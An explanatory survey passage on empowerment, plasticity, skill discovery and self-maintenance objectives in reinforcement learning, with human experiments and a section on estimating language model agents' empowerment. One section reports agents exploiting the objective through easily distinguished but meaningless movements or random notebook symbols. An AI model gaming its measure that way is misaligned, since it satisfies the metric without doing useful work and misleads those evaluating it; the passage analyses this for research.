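In a second test, a built-in rule pushed the agent along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. When part of the agent's behaviour came from seeking empowerment instead, it avoided getting stuck. Both versions of empowerment worked when there was no noise, but only process empowerment worked at a noise probability of 0.2.

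However, process empowerment measures more than control, because its formula includes the intermediate observations S₁…Sₜ as well as the actions. Suppose an agent sees a coin land, can't affect it, and still sees it one step later. The final observation is uncertain at the start, but the earlier one completely reveals it, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent controls nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They describe a version that would count only the effects of actions, but they don't have an equally convenient algorithm for it.

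Philippe Capdepuy had already proposed a closed-loop measure based on directed information:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations reveal. In the coin example, every term is correctly zero.

Closed-loop calculations take even more computation because they involve policies instead of action sequences. Tiomkin and colleagues suggest updating the policies for different time steps in parallel. They also hope to extend the method to continuous systems, where a linear approximation already keeps the computation for open-loop empowerment proportional to the number of time steps.

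### Potential and effective empowerment

All these maxima describe what an agent could do from a state, whether or not it does so. Ji and colleagues call this potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of behaviours gives, measured by the mutual information for those behaviours without taking the maximum. For an agent that picks two random moves on the open floor, effective empowerment is 3 bits and potential empowerment is 3.17 bits. For an agent that always goes left, effective empowerment is zero because its actions carry no information, but potential empowerment is unchanged.

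An agent that seeks potential empowerment uses the varied action sequences in the calculation to evaluate states, but does not try them all out. It moves to the state with the highest value it can find, and may then stay there and do very little. A curious agent would move on once it had nothing more to learn.

### Plasticity, the mirror image

An agent both influences its observations and responds to them. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the most information that its observations can carry into its later actions, given a set of environments it might face. They describe the agent as a function from past events to actions and the environment as a function from past events to observations, so swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment. An agent's plasticity is therefore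 the environment's empowerment, and the environment's plasticity is the agent's empowerment. Their version of directed information works for any chosen periods, so it can measure, for instance, how much a week of experience affects an agent's behaviour a month later.

They also prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. The total information shared by a series of actions and observations equals the influence of the actions on the observations plus the influence of the observations on the actions. Suppose an agent and its environment take turns sending each other one bit, twice each. The two actions contain at most 2 bits, so the two kinds of influence can't total more than 2 bits. If the first observation is random and the agent copies it in its second action, the environment's influence takes up 1 bit, which leaves at most 1 bit for the agent's influence.

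Responding to observations can also increase control. On the windy bridge, the agent needs to respond to the wind to control where it ends up. The actions can carry only a limited amount of information in total, but in many situations an agent is far from that limit.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment above zero. Whether a system passes this test depends on which behaviours the maximum covers. If we consider only its own fixed rule, a thermostat that always turns on the heating below 20°C has zero empowerment, even though it warms the room. Anyone who knows the past temperatures can work out what it did, so its actions add no information. The same is true of any deterministic program, including one that plays chess. If we instead take the maximum over all the rules the thermostat might have followed, its empowerment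 is positive, but that value describes the connections between the heater, the room and the sensor, not this particular thermostat. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) studies the corresponding narrow case for plasticity, with one agent in one environment.

### Do people seek empowerment?

In 2023, Brändle and colleagues tested whether empowerment explains how people explore a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. They measured empowerment by whether players made objects that would be useful for making further objects, and concluded that it contributes to exploration. This measure is a reasonable substitute for the formal definition if combinations always give the same result, because empowerment without noise depends only on the number of reachable outcomes. But players who wanted novelty, or simply wanted to collect as many objects as possible, would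 also have reason to make objects that lead to many others.

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen and colleagues tried to separate control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. In the first machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The second always produced the same size, and the third produced random sizes. The first machine's three slots give a user log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of control over the star's size. The other two machines give none.

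Participants watched nine stars come out of each machine, then had to make an extra-small star with a slot added to each machine. Later they said which machine they would keep for work, to "make new things", and which they would keep to play with. The table shows how many chose the first machine.

| Choice | Children | Adults | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make an extra-small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
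| To keep for work | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| To keep for play | 31% | 59% | 33% |

Participants also applied what they had learned to hats and to the brightness of light bulbs. When asked for hats of various sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%.

A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. One controlled size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

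Yiu and colleagues conclude that people search for and prefer relationships that increase their control, and use them to build causal models of the world. The results clearly show that people can recognise such relationships, but they are weaker evidence that people find control rewarding in itself. An agent with only extrinsic rewards would make the same choices. Someone asked for an extra-small star has a practical reason to use the machine that can reliably make one, and the same applies to making new things for work.

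The choice for play is a better test because participants had no goal. Adults still preferred the controllable machine, but children's choices were spread evenly across all three. Both groups also chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children's greater interest in randomness in the first study might reflect noisier answers or a particular sensitivity to information gain. Sensitivity to information gain would also fit the play results, since a child who has already worked out the first machine may hope to find a hidden pattern in the random one.

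The formula also doesn't explain one of the adults' preferences. The constant and random machines both provide zero bits, but adults avoided the random one more strongly when choosing a machine for work. They may have valued reliability separately, since a machine that always makes the same star is still useful for making that star.

Older experiments with infants come closer to testing control as a reward. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to infants' feet, so that kicking moved the mobile. Infants as young as three months learned to move it. In similar studies, infants often kept repeating the action after they had stopped watching the result, except for a brief glance to check that it had worked. This is hard to explain if the sight of the moving mobile was the reward. More recently, Sloan and colleagues found that infants alternated between kicking and lying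 still, observing the effects of both. Alternating gave them less movement to watch but more information about what their kicks did, so it could equally be a sign of curiosity.

John Watson found that infants smiled and cooed when their actions consistently moved a mobile, but not when it moved independently of them. This counts against variety as the source of their pleasure, but it doesn't entirely separate control from successful prediction, because a mobile that moves on its own is also harder for an infant to predict.

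## Maximising empowerment in large environments

Calculating empowerment exactly is practical only in small environments. In larger ones, such as Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, an agent that seeks empowerment has to estimate how much control it would have from a given state, and learn which states offer the most control and how to reach them. Most learned methods estimate this control by training a neural network to infer the agent's actions from what happened afterwards.

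### Guessing the cause from the outcome

Suppose an observer sees where an agent started and where it ended up, and has to guess which action it took. If the guesses are usually right, the action must have affected the outcome. The accuracy of the guesses therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the action and the outcome.

Let z be whatever the agent chose, which could be one action, a sequence of actions or the code that selects a skill. The agent starts in state s₀ and later reaches s₊. It picks z itself, so the program knows p(z). It does not know p(z|s₀,s₊), the true probability of each choice given the outcome, so it trains a network q(z|s₀,s₊) to approximate it. The mutual information can then be split into two parts:

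I(Z; S₊ | s₀) = 𝔼[log₂ p(z|s₀,s₊) − log₂ p(z)]

= 𝔼[log₂ q(z|s₀,s₊) − log₂ p(z)] + 𝔼[log₂ p(z|s₀,s₊) − log₂ q(z|s₀,s₊)]

The last term is the average distance between the true probabilities and the network's guesses, which is never negative. Leaving it out gives a lower bound:

I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≥ 𝔼[log₂ q(z|s₀,s₊) − log₂ p(z)]

Empowerment is the largest value that I can take, so the bound applies to empowerment as well.

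On the slippery floor described earlier, the agent reaches the intended cell with probability 0.7, and one-step empowerment is 0.64 bits. If the network assigns each of the four moves a probability of 0.25 regardless of the outcome, the bound is 0 bits. If it correctly assigns 0.7 to the move that matches the outcome, the bound is the full 0.64 bits. If it is overconfident and assigns that move 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the bound is −0.02 bits. A network that guesses poorly therefore makes the agent's control look smaller than it is. However, the bound is guaranteed not to exceed the true value only on average over fresh outcomes, and a network that has memorised its training data can give too high an estimate on that data.

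A program could instead predict the outcome from the action, but Belikov points out that this is usually much harder. In the grid, only one move leads from a given cell to a given neighbour, while four next cells are possible. If the observations are images, the program would need probabilities for whole images rather than for a few moves.

### From action sequences to skills

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende used this bound in 2015 to build agents that sought empowerment without a table of states. Their network predicted a whole sequence of actions from the first and last states, so it estimated open-loop empowerment.

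Variational intrinsic control, by Karol Gregor, Rezende and Daan Wierstra, replaced the action sequence with a code z. The agent draws z and follows the policy π(a|s,z), which can respond to each new observation, and a network predicts z from the agent's final state. This established the link between empowerment and skill discovery, in which an agent learns varied behaviours without a task.

A well-known method of skill discovery is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need" (2019). Its network guesses the code from individual states that the agent visits, and the agent earns

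r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

along with a bonus for varied actions. With eight equally likely codes, the reward is 3 bits in a state that identifies the code with certainty, and zero in a state that reveals nothing about it. The skills therefore spread into separate territories. A drawback, according to Belikov, is that DIAYN discourages two skills from reaching the same state in different ways. A robot would have no reason to learn both to drop a spoon into a mug and to scoop the spoon up with the mug.

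METRA (2024) and related methods restrict how the network can tell skills apart. In the version that Ji and colleagues use, each code is a direction, and its score is proportional to

z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀))

where φ is a learned function that turns a state into a list of numbers. The score is high if the agent has moved far in direction z in this learned space, which encourages skills that keep going instead of stopping near the start.

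Skill discovery usually starts from one state or a few similar ones. It increases effective empowerment there but gives the agent no reason to look for a better starting point. An agent that only discovers skills is like a cook who learns to make more dishes from what is in the cupboard. An agent that seeks potential empowerment is like a cook who also goes shopping so that more dishes become possible.

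### Two policies that train each other

Ji and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called Skills Estimate Empowerment. A skill policy tests how much the agent can do from a state, and a potential policy learns to reach the states where these tests give the best results. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The potential policy acts for a fixed time, 100 steps in the main experiments. The state it reaches is s₀.
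2. The program draws a random code z, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to pick z out from other codes, given s₀ and a later state. The delay between the two states is random, so the classifier learns about both immediate and distant consequences.
4. The skill policy earns reward when the classifier can identify its code, so the skills become easier to tell apart.
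5. The program estimates the empowerment of a state by averaging the expected reward of eight random skills started there.
6. This average is the reward for the potential policy.

Alternating between the policies in one episode matters because the estimate is useful only in states where the agent has practised its skills. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the original starting position, the agent still learned meaningful skills there, but the potential policy no longer reliably reached the places where the agent has the most control.

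If the classifier is perfect and the policy improvements are exact, repeating the classifier and skill steps provably never lowers the mutual information from a fixed starting state. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

### Robots, balls and blocks

Ji and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated environments with continuous movement. In Ant and AntSoccer, a four-legged robot shares a closed arena with a ball. In BuilderBench, a gripper can move three cubes.

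| Environment | Outcomes that count | What the potential policy did | What the skills did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 measurements of the robot and ball | Walked to the centre of the arena | Walked off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Walked to the ball | Kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The cubes' positions | Moved the gripper behind the cubes and stayed there | Knocked the cubes in different directions |

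The difference between Ant and AntSoccer comes mainly from which measurements count as the outcome. When all 42 count, the robot can produce many outcomes without touching the ball, so it seeks open space. When only the ball's position counts, the robot has no control over the outcome until it reaches the ball.

Ji and colleagues compared their algorithm with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a 2020 method that learns a model of the environment simple enough that a formula gives the empowerment. In Ant, robots trained with either of these earlier methods barely moved. In AntSoccer, the robot trained with LatentGCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the robot should have less control over it.

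These comparisons depend on the researchers' own versions of the older methods, because neither had complete public code. On a pendulum and a ball in a box, their versions behaved as earlier work had reported, which suggests they were reasonable. But both older methods measure open-loop empowerment, and Mohamed and Rezende's used a horizon of only 30 steps because it was unstable. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of the two-policy design from the benefit of skills that can react to what happens.

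### Distinguishable but meaningless movements

High mutual information does not guarantee useful control, because it depends on how well outcomes can be told apart, not on how much they differ. Suppose a robot arm has 256 equally likely skills, each of which holds its fingertip at a different position, with neighbouring positions a hundredth of a millimetre apart. If the arm's sensors are precise enough for a classifier to identify the skill every time, the mutual information between skills and outcomes is 8 bits. It would also be 8 bits if the skills put a cup in 256 different places around a kitchen.

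In a continuous world without noise, there may be no upper limit at all. Belikov considers an agent whose next state is its action plus some noise. If both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_A for the action and σ_N for the noise, then

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ_A²/σ_N²)

With σ_A = 1 and σ_N = 0.1, this is 3.3 bits. With σ_N = 0.001 it is 10 bits, and it goes to infinity as the noise disappears.

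Using a fixed number of skills sets a maximum, but creates a different problem. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) points out that without noise, K skills reach a mutual information of γ log₂ K as soon as no two of their paths share a later state, however close together the paths are. With the paper's 50 skills and γ = 0.99, that is about 5.6 bits. Nearly every state may then have the same value, as happens when the horizon is too long.

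Belikov describes how an agent could exploit this. A robot might wave its limbs in patterns that are easy to classify. An agent in a circular area might divide it into slices and make each skill a tiny step into a different slice. Larger movements can also be meaningless. For example, an agent with a notebook can fill it with random symbols, which perfectly record its actions.

Ji and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of the algorithm at a time, show that this problem occurs in practice. One version had a more flexible classifier that could use any difference between the two states. In Ant, this version had a higher empowerment estimate than the standard one, but the robot ended up far from the centre. In AntSoccer, its skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 in the standard version.

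One remedy is to add noise. Ji and colleagues add it to the states when they train the classifier, so the classifier cannot rely on very small differences. Garg and colleagues add it to the agent's actions, which makes skills with nearby paths hard to tell apart. In both cases, the designer must decide how large a difference has to be to count. A noise level that suits a walking robot would hide everything a watch-repairing robot does. Noise also doesn't help with the notebook, where the symbols are easy to tell apart.

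A rising estimate is therefore not enough to show that training worked. Ji and colleagues also measured how close the robot came to the centre or the ball, and how close the gripper came to the cubes. These checks are sensible, but they only work if researchers already know where an agent should have control. In an unfamiliar environment, researchers would have much less to check the estimate against.

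### Gathering, building and surviving in Crafter

The game Crafter is a more open-ended test. Players collect wood and stone, make tools, eat, drink, sleep and fight zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, such as placing a crafting table or making a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues used a fast version in which each observation contains 1,345 numbers, but they defined empowerment only over the 12 that describe the inventory.

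After a billion steps of training, the agent consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode without any reward for doing so. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier intrinsic exploration method unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. Their agent's count covers 100 steps under the potential policy and up to 900 under a random skill, so it measures what the two policies achieve together.

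The comparison is uneven because the algorithm also used about 0.9 extra simulated steps for every step in the official count. It used these to train the classifier, by copying game states and trying out fresh skills from them. This requires a simulator that can copy its state, so it could not be done in the real world. The choice of inventory probably helped too, because many achievements involve collecting materials or making tools, which change the inventory directly.

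Another ablation makes it harder to credit empowerment with the whole result. The classifier's raw score encourages exploration but does not give a lower bound on empowerment. Subtracting a term based on the scores of other codes gives a lower bound but discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues started with the raw score and phased in the subtraction between 30% and 80% of the way through training. Using the raw score throughout led to the best score in the game, more than 9 achievements, even though this reward did not estimate empowerment. Subtracting the term from the start led to far fewer achievements.

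The potential policy gathered wood and saplings, which the skills then used to make tools, mine and build. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house to defend itself against enemies at night. Agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, as one would expect, since an agent loses all control when it dies. An agent rewarded only for each step it stayed alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

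The main examples of these behaviours come from one training run each. Ji and colleagues also show structures from the other four runs, but only in selected episodes, so it is unclear how often agents built them. It is also unclear whether agents built the house for protection. Placing a plant or a table changes the inventory by using up materials, and this would make skills easier to tell apart even if the structure protected nothing. A better test would be to remove the enemies and see whether the agents still built structures.

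In an earlier study, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), agents restructured a small three-dimensional block world to increase their empowerment, and what they built depended on the kind of body they had. Those agents estimated their empowerment with a fast approximation for worlds without randomness, while the Crafter agents had to learn both their skills and the value of each state.

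### People in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines which intrinsic rewards best match human exploration in Crafter. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without being told the game's aims or shown a score. The researchers compared them with agents trained for a million steps on one of two intrinsic rewards or on an extrinsic reward tailored to the game.

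Adults explored better than the intrinsically motivated agents on every measure. The agent with the extrinsic reward also beat the intrinsically motivated agents on most measures and roughly matched adults on achievements per episode. This suggests that the intrinsic rewards were a large part of why those agents did worse.

Lidayan and colleagues then used each player's record to calculate the entropy of the states visited, the information gained, and empowerment. In both adults and children, entropy and empowerment correlated with achievements, but information gain did not. This may be because players can gain information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the more useful signal early in exploration and empowerment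 later on.

The measure of empowerment covers only one step, because most of the important changes in Crafter happen in one step. It leaves out ordinary walking and defines a state by what the player is facing, what the player is carrying and any improvement in condition, such as health. For each state, it calculates how much control the player has, based on the player's past actions there, then adds up the results for all states. It treats actions the player never tried as having random effects.

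This makes some correlation with achievements likely whatever motivates the players. Making a pickaxe changes the inventory and so puts the player in new states, each of which can add to the total. The sum measures how much control a player has discovered over the whole game, while Ji and colleagues' agents seek individual states that offer a lot of control. The study shows that good explorers discover more ways to affect the world, but not that they explore for the sake of control.

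### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

Testing skills by acting is slow and, for a real robot, potentially dangerous. Garg and colleagues instead estimate potential empowerment from existing recordings. This is difficult because the estimate depends on the outcomes of skills that the recordings don't contain.

Their solution is to learn where each skill would lead. Let p_z(s₊|s,a) be the probability of finding the agent in s₊ at a random later time if it takes action a in state s and then follows skill z. This probability satisfies

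p_z(s₊|s,a) = (1 − γ)·1[s₊ = s] + γ·𝔼[p_z(s₊|s′)]

where s′ is the next state and 1[s₊ = s] is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. In other words, the future from s consists of s itself and the future from the next state. Each update needs only one recorded step, so the program can piece together routes that no recording contains in full. It then adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, but penalises actions that differ too much from the recorded ones.

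The resulting maps mostly match intuition. Empowerment peaks around the ball in the soccer arena and at junctions in a maze, and it collapses at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit. In a recorded soccer episode, empowerment rises as the robot approaches the ball and drops when the robot kicks the ball away. Empowerment also falls when a robot arm lifts a cube, because the gripper must stay closed to hold it. Garg and colleagues had no exact values to compare with, so they could only judge the maps by eye. Of the four existing methods they adapted for comparison, only one captured the broad pattern, and its map was noisy.

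The empowerment estimate can also be too low in states where the recordings show little variety in behaviour, even if the robot has many options there. In one dataset, the robot mostly dribbled when it was near the ball. When Garg and colleagues made the skills follow the recorded actions too closely, every skill dribbled there, and the map showed a drop in empowerment at the ball.

They then used the estimate to help agents explore. Simply rewarding empowerment can keep an agent in one good spot, as it did with the gripper behind the cubes. Their bonus depends on the highest empowerment reached during an episode, so an agent can visit a junction and move on without losing reward. The bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the other four. They tried three bonus sizes for each combination and reported the best, which gave the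 agent with the bonus some advantage over the agent without it.

### Language model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents rather than to train them. A language model agent reads text and acts by writing text, for example to click a link or call a program. Evaluating one normally requires people to design tasks and decide what counts as success. Song and colleagues propose instead to measure how much the agent's actions influence what happens later.

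They measure effective empowerment, averaged over the states the agent actually visits:

𝓔(π) = 𝔼[I(Aₜ; S₊ | sₜ)]

Counting outcomes fails with text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. The EELMA method converts each text into a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one, once given the action and once without it. The average difference between the two scores estimates the mutual information.

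To check the method, Song and colleagues used text versions of a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. They could calculate the true empowerment values in both. The estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values and remained accurate when the researchers reworded the descriptions. Song and colleagues also report that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance in these games and in more realistic tests of web browsing and tool use. They suggest that actions with unusually high empowerment could help people find the moments in an agent's behaviour that most need monitoring.

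The measure can be calculated without scoring success, but it still depends on the tasks. In the grid, the agent had to reach a randomly chosen square. If the square had always been the same, a perfect agent that took the same best move in each state would have had zero effective empowerment, like the earlier agent that always goes left. Because varied goals make a competent agent's actions vary, a fair comparison between two models requires giving them the same mix of goals.

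The theoretical link to performance also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over possible states. This is reasonable in a grid where any free square can be the goal, but much less so in programming, where a few versions of a program work and a vast number don't. An agent that could break a program in many distinguishable ways would have high empowerment even if it couldn't fix the program.

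## Drives to stay alive and keep acting

In the game Crafter, agents that sought empowerment learned to dodge enemies, because dying would end their control over the environment. Almost any goal that takes time gives an agent a similar reason to survive, as a means to that goal. Some researchers have instead made self-maintenance the objective. Their agents try to keep their bodily state near a set point, keep having experiences that are normal for them, or keep many future actions open.

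### Keeping the body near a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define rewards as outcomes that meet the body's needs. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* explains, they treat the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable the body regulates. The further this point is from the set point, the stronger the motivation.

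An event is rewarding if it shortens the distance. With a single variable and squared distance, the reward is

r = (H\* − H)² − (H\* − H′)²

where H\* is the set point, H is the level before the event and H′ is the level after it. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3 units. At level 6, the meal reduces the squared distance from 16 to 1, so it earns 15. At level 9, it overshoots to 12 and increases the squared distance from 1 to 4, so it earns −3. The first units of food are also worth the most. From level 6, the three units earn 7, 5 and 3.

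Most theories of reinforcement learning assume that food is rewarding. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* criticises them for not explaining where such rewards come from or how the state of the body changes their value. The homeostatic formula explains both, and it makes hunger and thirst comparable because the agent can add the squared distances for energy and water.

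Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. For the simple reward above, a short calculation shows why. If Dₜ is the squared distance at time t, the discounted sum of rewards is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the sum only by keeping later distances small. It also cannot gain by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. With γ = 0.9, dropping from 10 to 6 gives a reward of −16, and returning to 10 one step later gives only 14.4 after discounting.

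In the same equation, D₀ is zero for an agent at its set point, and everything that follows can only subtract from it. The best possible future is therefore worth zero, and any future that includes some hunger is worth less. If death ended the sum, a well-fed agent would do better to die now than to get hungry later, so the designer has to count death as a lasting deviation from the set point. For example, if a dead body stays at level 0 forever, dying lowers the value of the well-fed agent's future by 100.

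Under the formula, an agent whose needs are met also has nothing more to gain. The formula can therefore explain a well-fed rat's exploration only if exploring helps the rat avoid later deficits.

### Avoiding what is improbable for one's kind

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the free energy principle, the idea that living things keep themselves in the limited range of states where they can persist. In this theory, an agent has a probability distribution P(o) over observations, which describes what is normal for that kind of agent. For a human, a body temperature of 37°C is probable and 30°C is very improbable. The agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to observations that are probable under P(o).

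In this theory, an observation is therefore "surprising" if it is rare for that kind of agent, even if the agent predicted it. Someone who wades into a freezing lake may predict exactly how cold they will become, but the cold is still surprising because people are rarely so cold. Active inference agents avoid such observations, whereas curious agents seek out observations they cannot predict.

Critics object that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen, but animals do not behave like this.

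One reply is that sitting hungry in the dark is improbable for most animals. Suppose an animal's distribution gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry 0.1. In a dark room without food, it is sure to be hungry, so its surprise is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. Outside, it would find food 80% of the time, so its expected surprise would be 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32, or about 0.79 bits. It should therefore leave the room.

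The other reply is that active inference agents also seek information. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, sets out the quantity they minimise, called expected free energy. In bits, it is

G = −𝔼[log₂ P(o)] − information gain

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sign shows which. Reading the sign provides 1 bit of information and so lowers G by 1, even though the sign is not food. Staying in a dark room provides no such information, so it does not lower G in this way.

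The first reply is stronger than the second, because information gain runs out once the agent knows its surroundings, and from then on only the distribution P(o) can keep it out of the dark room. P(o) does this by acting much like a reward function, so an agent that expected darkness and hunger would stay in the room. Kiefer accepts that these preferences can function like explicit rewards and that researchers sometimes set them by hand. He prefers to derive them from the states in which a homeostatic system must remain to persist. This gives a principled reason for the preferences, but someone still has to work out what those states are.

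### Rewarding the variety of future actions

The maximum occupancy principle, introduced earlier as a candidate for the one permanent objective, needs neither set points nor preferred observations. In Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues' *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), the value of a state is

V(s) = 𝔼 Σ γᵗ [H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

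The two entropies are those of the agent's actions and the environment's responses, as in the earlier formula, with β in place of α. In most of the experiments β was zero, so only the variety of actions counted.

The choice of entropy follows from three requirements on the reward for taking a path. The reward should be larger for less probable paths, it should change smoothly with the path's probability p, and the expected rewards for successive steps should add up to the expected reward for the whole path. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only −log p, multiplied by a positive constant, meets all three, which makes the expected reward proportional to the entropy of the paths.

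The formula has no term for survival, but an agent that dies loses all the variety that would have followed. Its only remaining "action" is to stay as it is, so its entropy is zero forever.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 0, and an agent must choose between two routes. On the first, it has no choice for two steps, then reaches food and has three options at every step forever. On the second, it has three options at each of two steps, then dies. The paper uses natural logarithms, so three equally likely options have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10.

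- The route to food is worth (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) × 1.10 = 8.90.
- The route to death is worth (1 + 0.9) × 1.10 = 2.09.

The agent therefore has good reason to give up its freedom for two steps. An objective that rewards variety can thus produce single-minded behaviour. But if the discount factor γ is below about 0.71, the two free steps are worth more than everything after the food, and the agent should choose the route to death.

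The best policy also gives every available action a nonzero probability, proportional to e raised to the discounted value of what follows. At a fork leading to the two futures above, it favours food by about 460 to 1. An agent that kept coming to such forks would eventually take the fatal route.

Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed an earlier, related principle, causal entropic forces, in a 2013 paper. Moreno-Bote and colleagues derive it from their general formula by fixing a horizon and considering only the entropy of the final state. The agent's choice can then depend on the horizon. Suppose that, in the example above, every sequence of free choices leads to a different state. With a horizon of two steps, the fatal route has nine possible final states and the route to food has one, so the principle favours the fatal route. At four steps, both routes have nine, because the different places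 where the agent could lie dead still count as states. The route to food has more final states only from five steps onwards.

### Four rooms, a cat and a swinging pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agent with a survival agent, which received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. In most comparisons, they made the survival agent act at random just often enough that the two agents lived equally long on average.

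In the first test, an agent moved around four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms and, unless meals were very small, every location in them. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to food. The survival agent, which here also received a tiny bonus for reaching food, spent most of its time near one food source, although 45% of its actions were random. An agent that moved only at random starved before it had seen much of the rooms.

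In the second test, the agent was a mouse with a safe home, and a cat chased it. The mouse often teased the cat and then led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The occupancy agent ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while about 90% of the survival agent's circuits were clockwise. The occupancy agent also ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

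The third test used a cart with a pole hinged on top. The agent "died" if the pole tilted more than 36° or the cart hit the edge of its track. The survival agent kept the pole almost upright, as far from death as possible. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers compare to dancing.

The four-legged robot described earlier gave similar results. The occupancy agent roamed widely, while the survival agent hardly moved for long periods. When the researchers added an energy supply and a distant food source, the occupancy agent went directly to the food, usually arriving sooner than the survival agent, and then wandered off in various directions. One of the five trained survival agents often failed to find the food, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

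These comparisons show that the occupancy agent uses randomness well, varying its behaviour when mistakes do little harm and no longer varying it when they could be fatal. The survival agent acts randomly at any time. The comparisons do not show that a reward for survival must lead to dull behaviour, because the survival agent would have to be inventive too in a world where staying alive required constant invention.

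In the final task, which did not involve death, an agent shared an area with a pet that moved at random. The agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that restricted only the pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent treated the lever as one more available action. With β = 1, the agent left it open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some variety in its own actions so that the pet can move more freely. But the agent earns the extra reward because the pet is unpredictable, so a ball bouncing around at random would have earned it just as much.

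### A test with hidden food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested active inference in the four rooms and with the pole, and found that it produced much less varied behaviour. They prove that in a deterministic world, with an infinite discounted future, their version of active inference is equivalent to the survival agent. Kiefer objects that the agents in these experiments could see everything relevant, so active inference's drive to resolve uncertainty had no effect.

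In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested an agent on a task with hidden information. Two food sources stood in opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid. Each emptied and refilled at random, and the agent could see whether a source had food only by standing on it. A meal provided 15 units of energy, the agent could store up to 30, and each step used one.

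The active inference agent treated all living states as equally normal and death as very improbable. It minimised the sum of risk, which measured how far the states it expected differed from its preferences, and ambiguity, which measured how little its observations would reveal about the food. A parameter d determined how strictly it followed its best option. At d = 10, it lived for 4,883 steps on average and spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source. At d = 0.5, it roamed over most of the grid but lived for 539 steps.

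The agent sought out places where it could learn something, which partly answers the dark room objection, but it then stayed at the food sources. These were the only places with anything to learn, so both risk and ambiguity led it there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more in a world where uncertainty is spread across many places.

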